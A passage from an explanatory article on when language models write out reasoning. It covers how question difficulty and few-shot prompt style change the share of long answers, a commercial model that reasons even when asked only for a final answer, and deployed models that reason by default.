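The models were also somewhat more likely to give long answers to harder questions. Ariel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how often the other models got it wrong without reasoning. On both mathematics tests, each additional 10 percentage points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. A model that gave long answers to 30% of questions with a difficulty of 10% would give them to about 50% of questions with a difficulty of 90%.

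The style of the prompt had a much larger effect than the difficulty of the question on whether the models wrote out their reasoning. Showing the models five questions with bare answers reduced the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, which divides the odds of a long answer by almost 19.

The same thing happens in Qwen4-Max, a strong commercial model. With its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions when asked only for the final answer. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over those answers, but by 16.0 points over answers that the researchers had cut short. The model was already reasoning when asked only for the final answer, so a developer who measured only the smaller gain might wrongly conclude that it rarely needs to reason.

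These models had gone through various kinds of training, so the experiment can't show that outcome rewards caused the habit. But the result is consistent with what Zhu and colleagues saw when they trained hybrid models in non-thinking mode and thinking behavior returned.

### Choosing effort in deployed models

Some current models no longer offer a direct mode. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and don't let users switch reasoning off. A user can still ask for a short answer, but the model may still reason before giving it.

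It is harder to establish how these models determine how long to reason. Kim and colleagues describe the routing in proprietary models as opaque. In open hybrid models such as Qwen3, as in Ring-Zero, the user or developer still chooses the mode or level of effort through the prompt.
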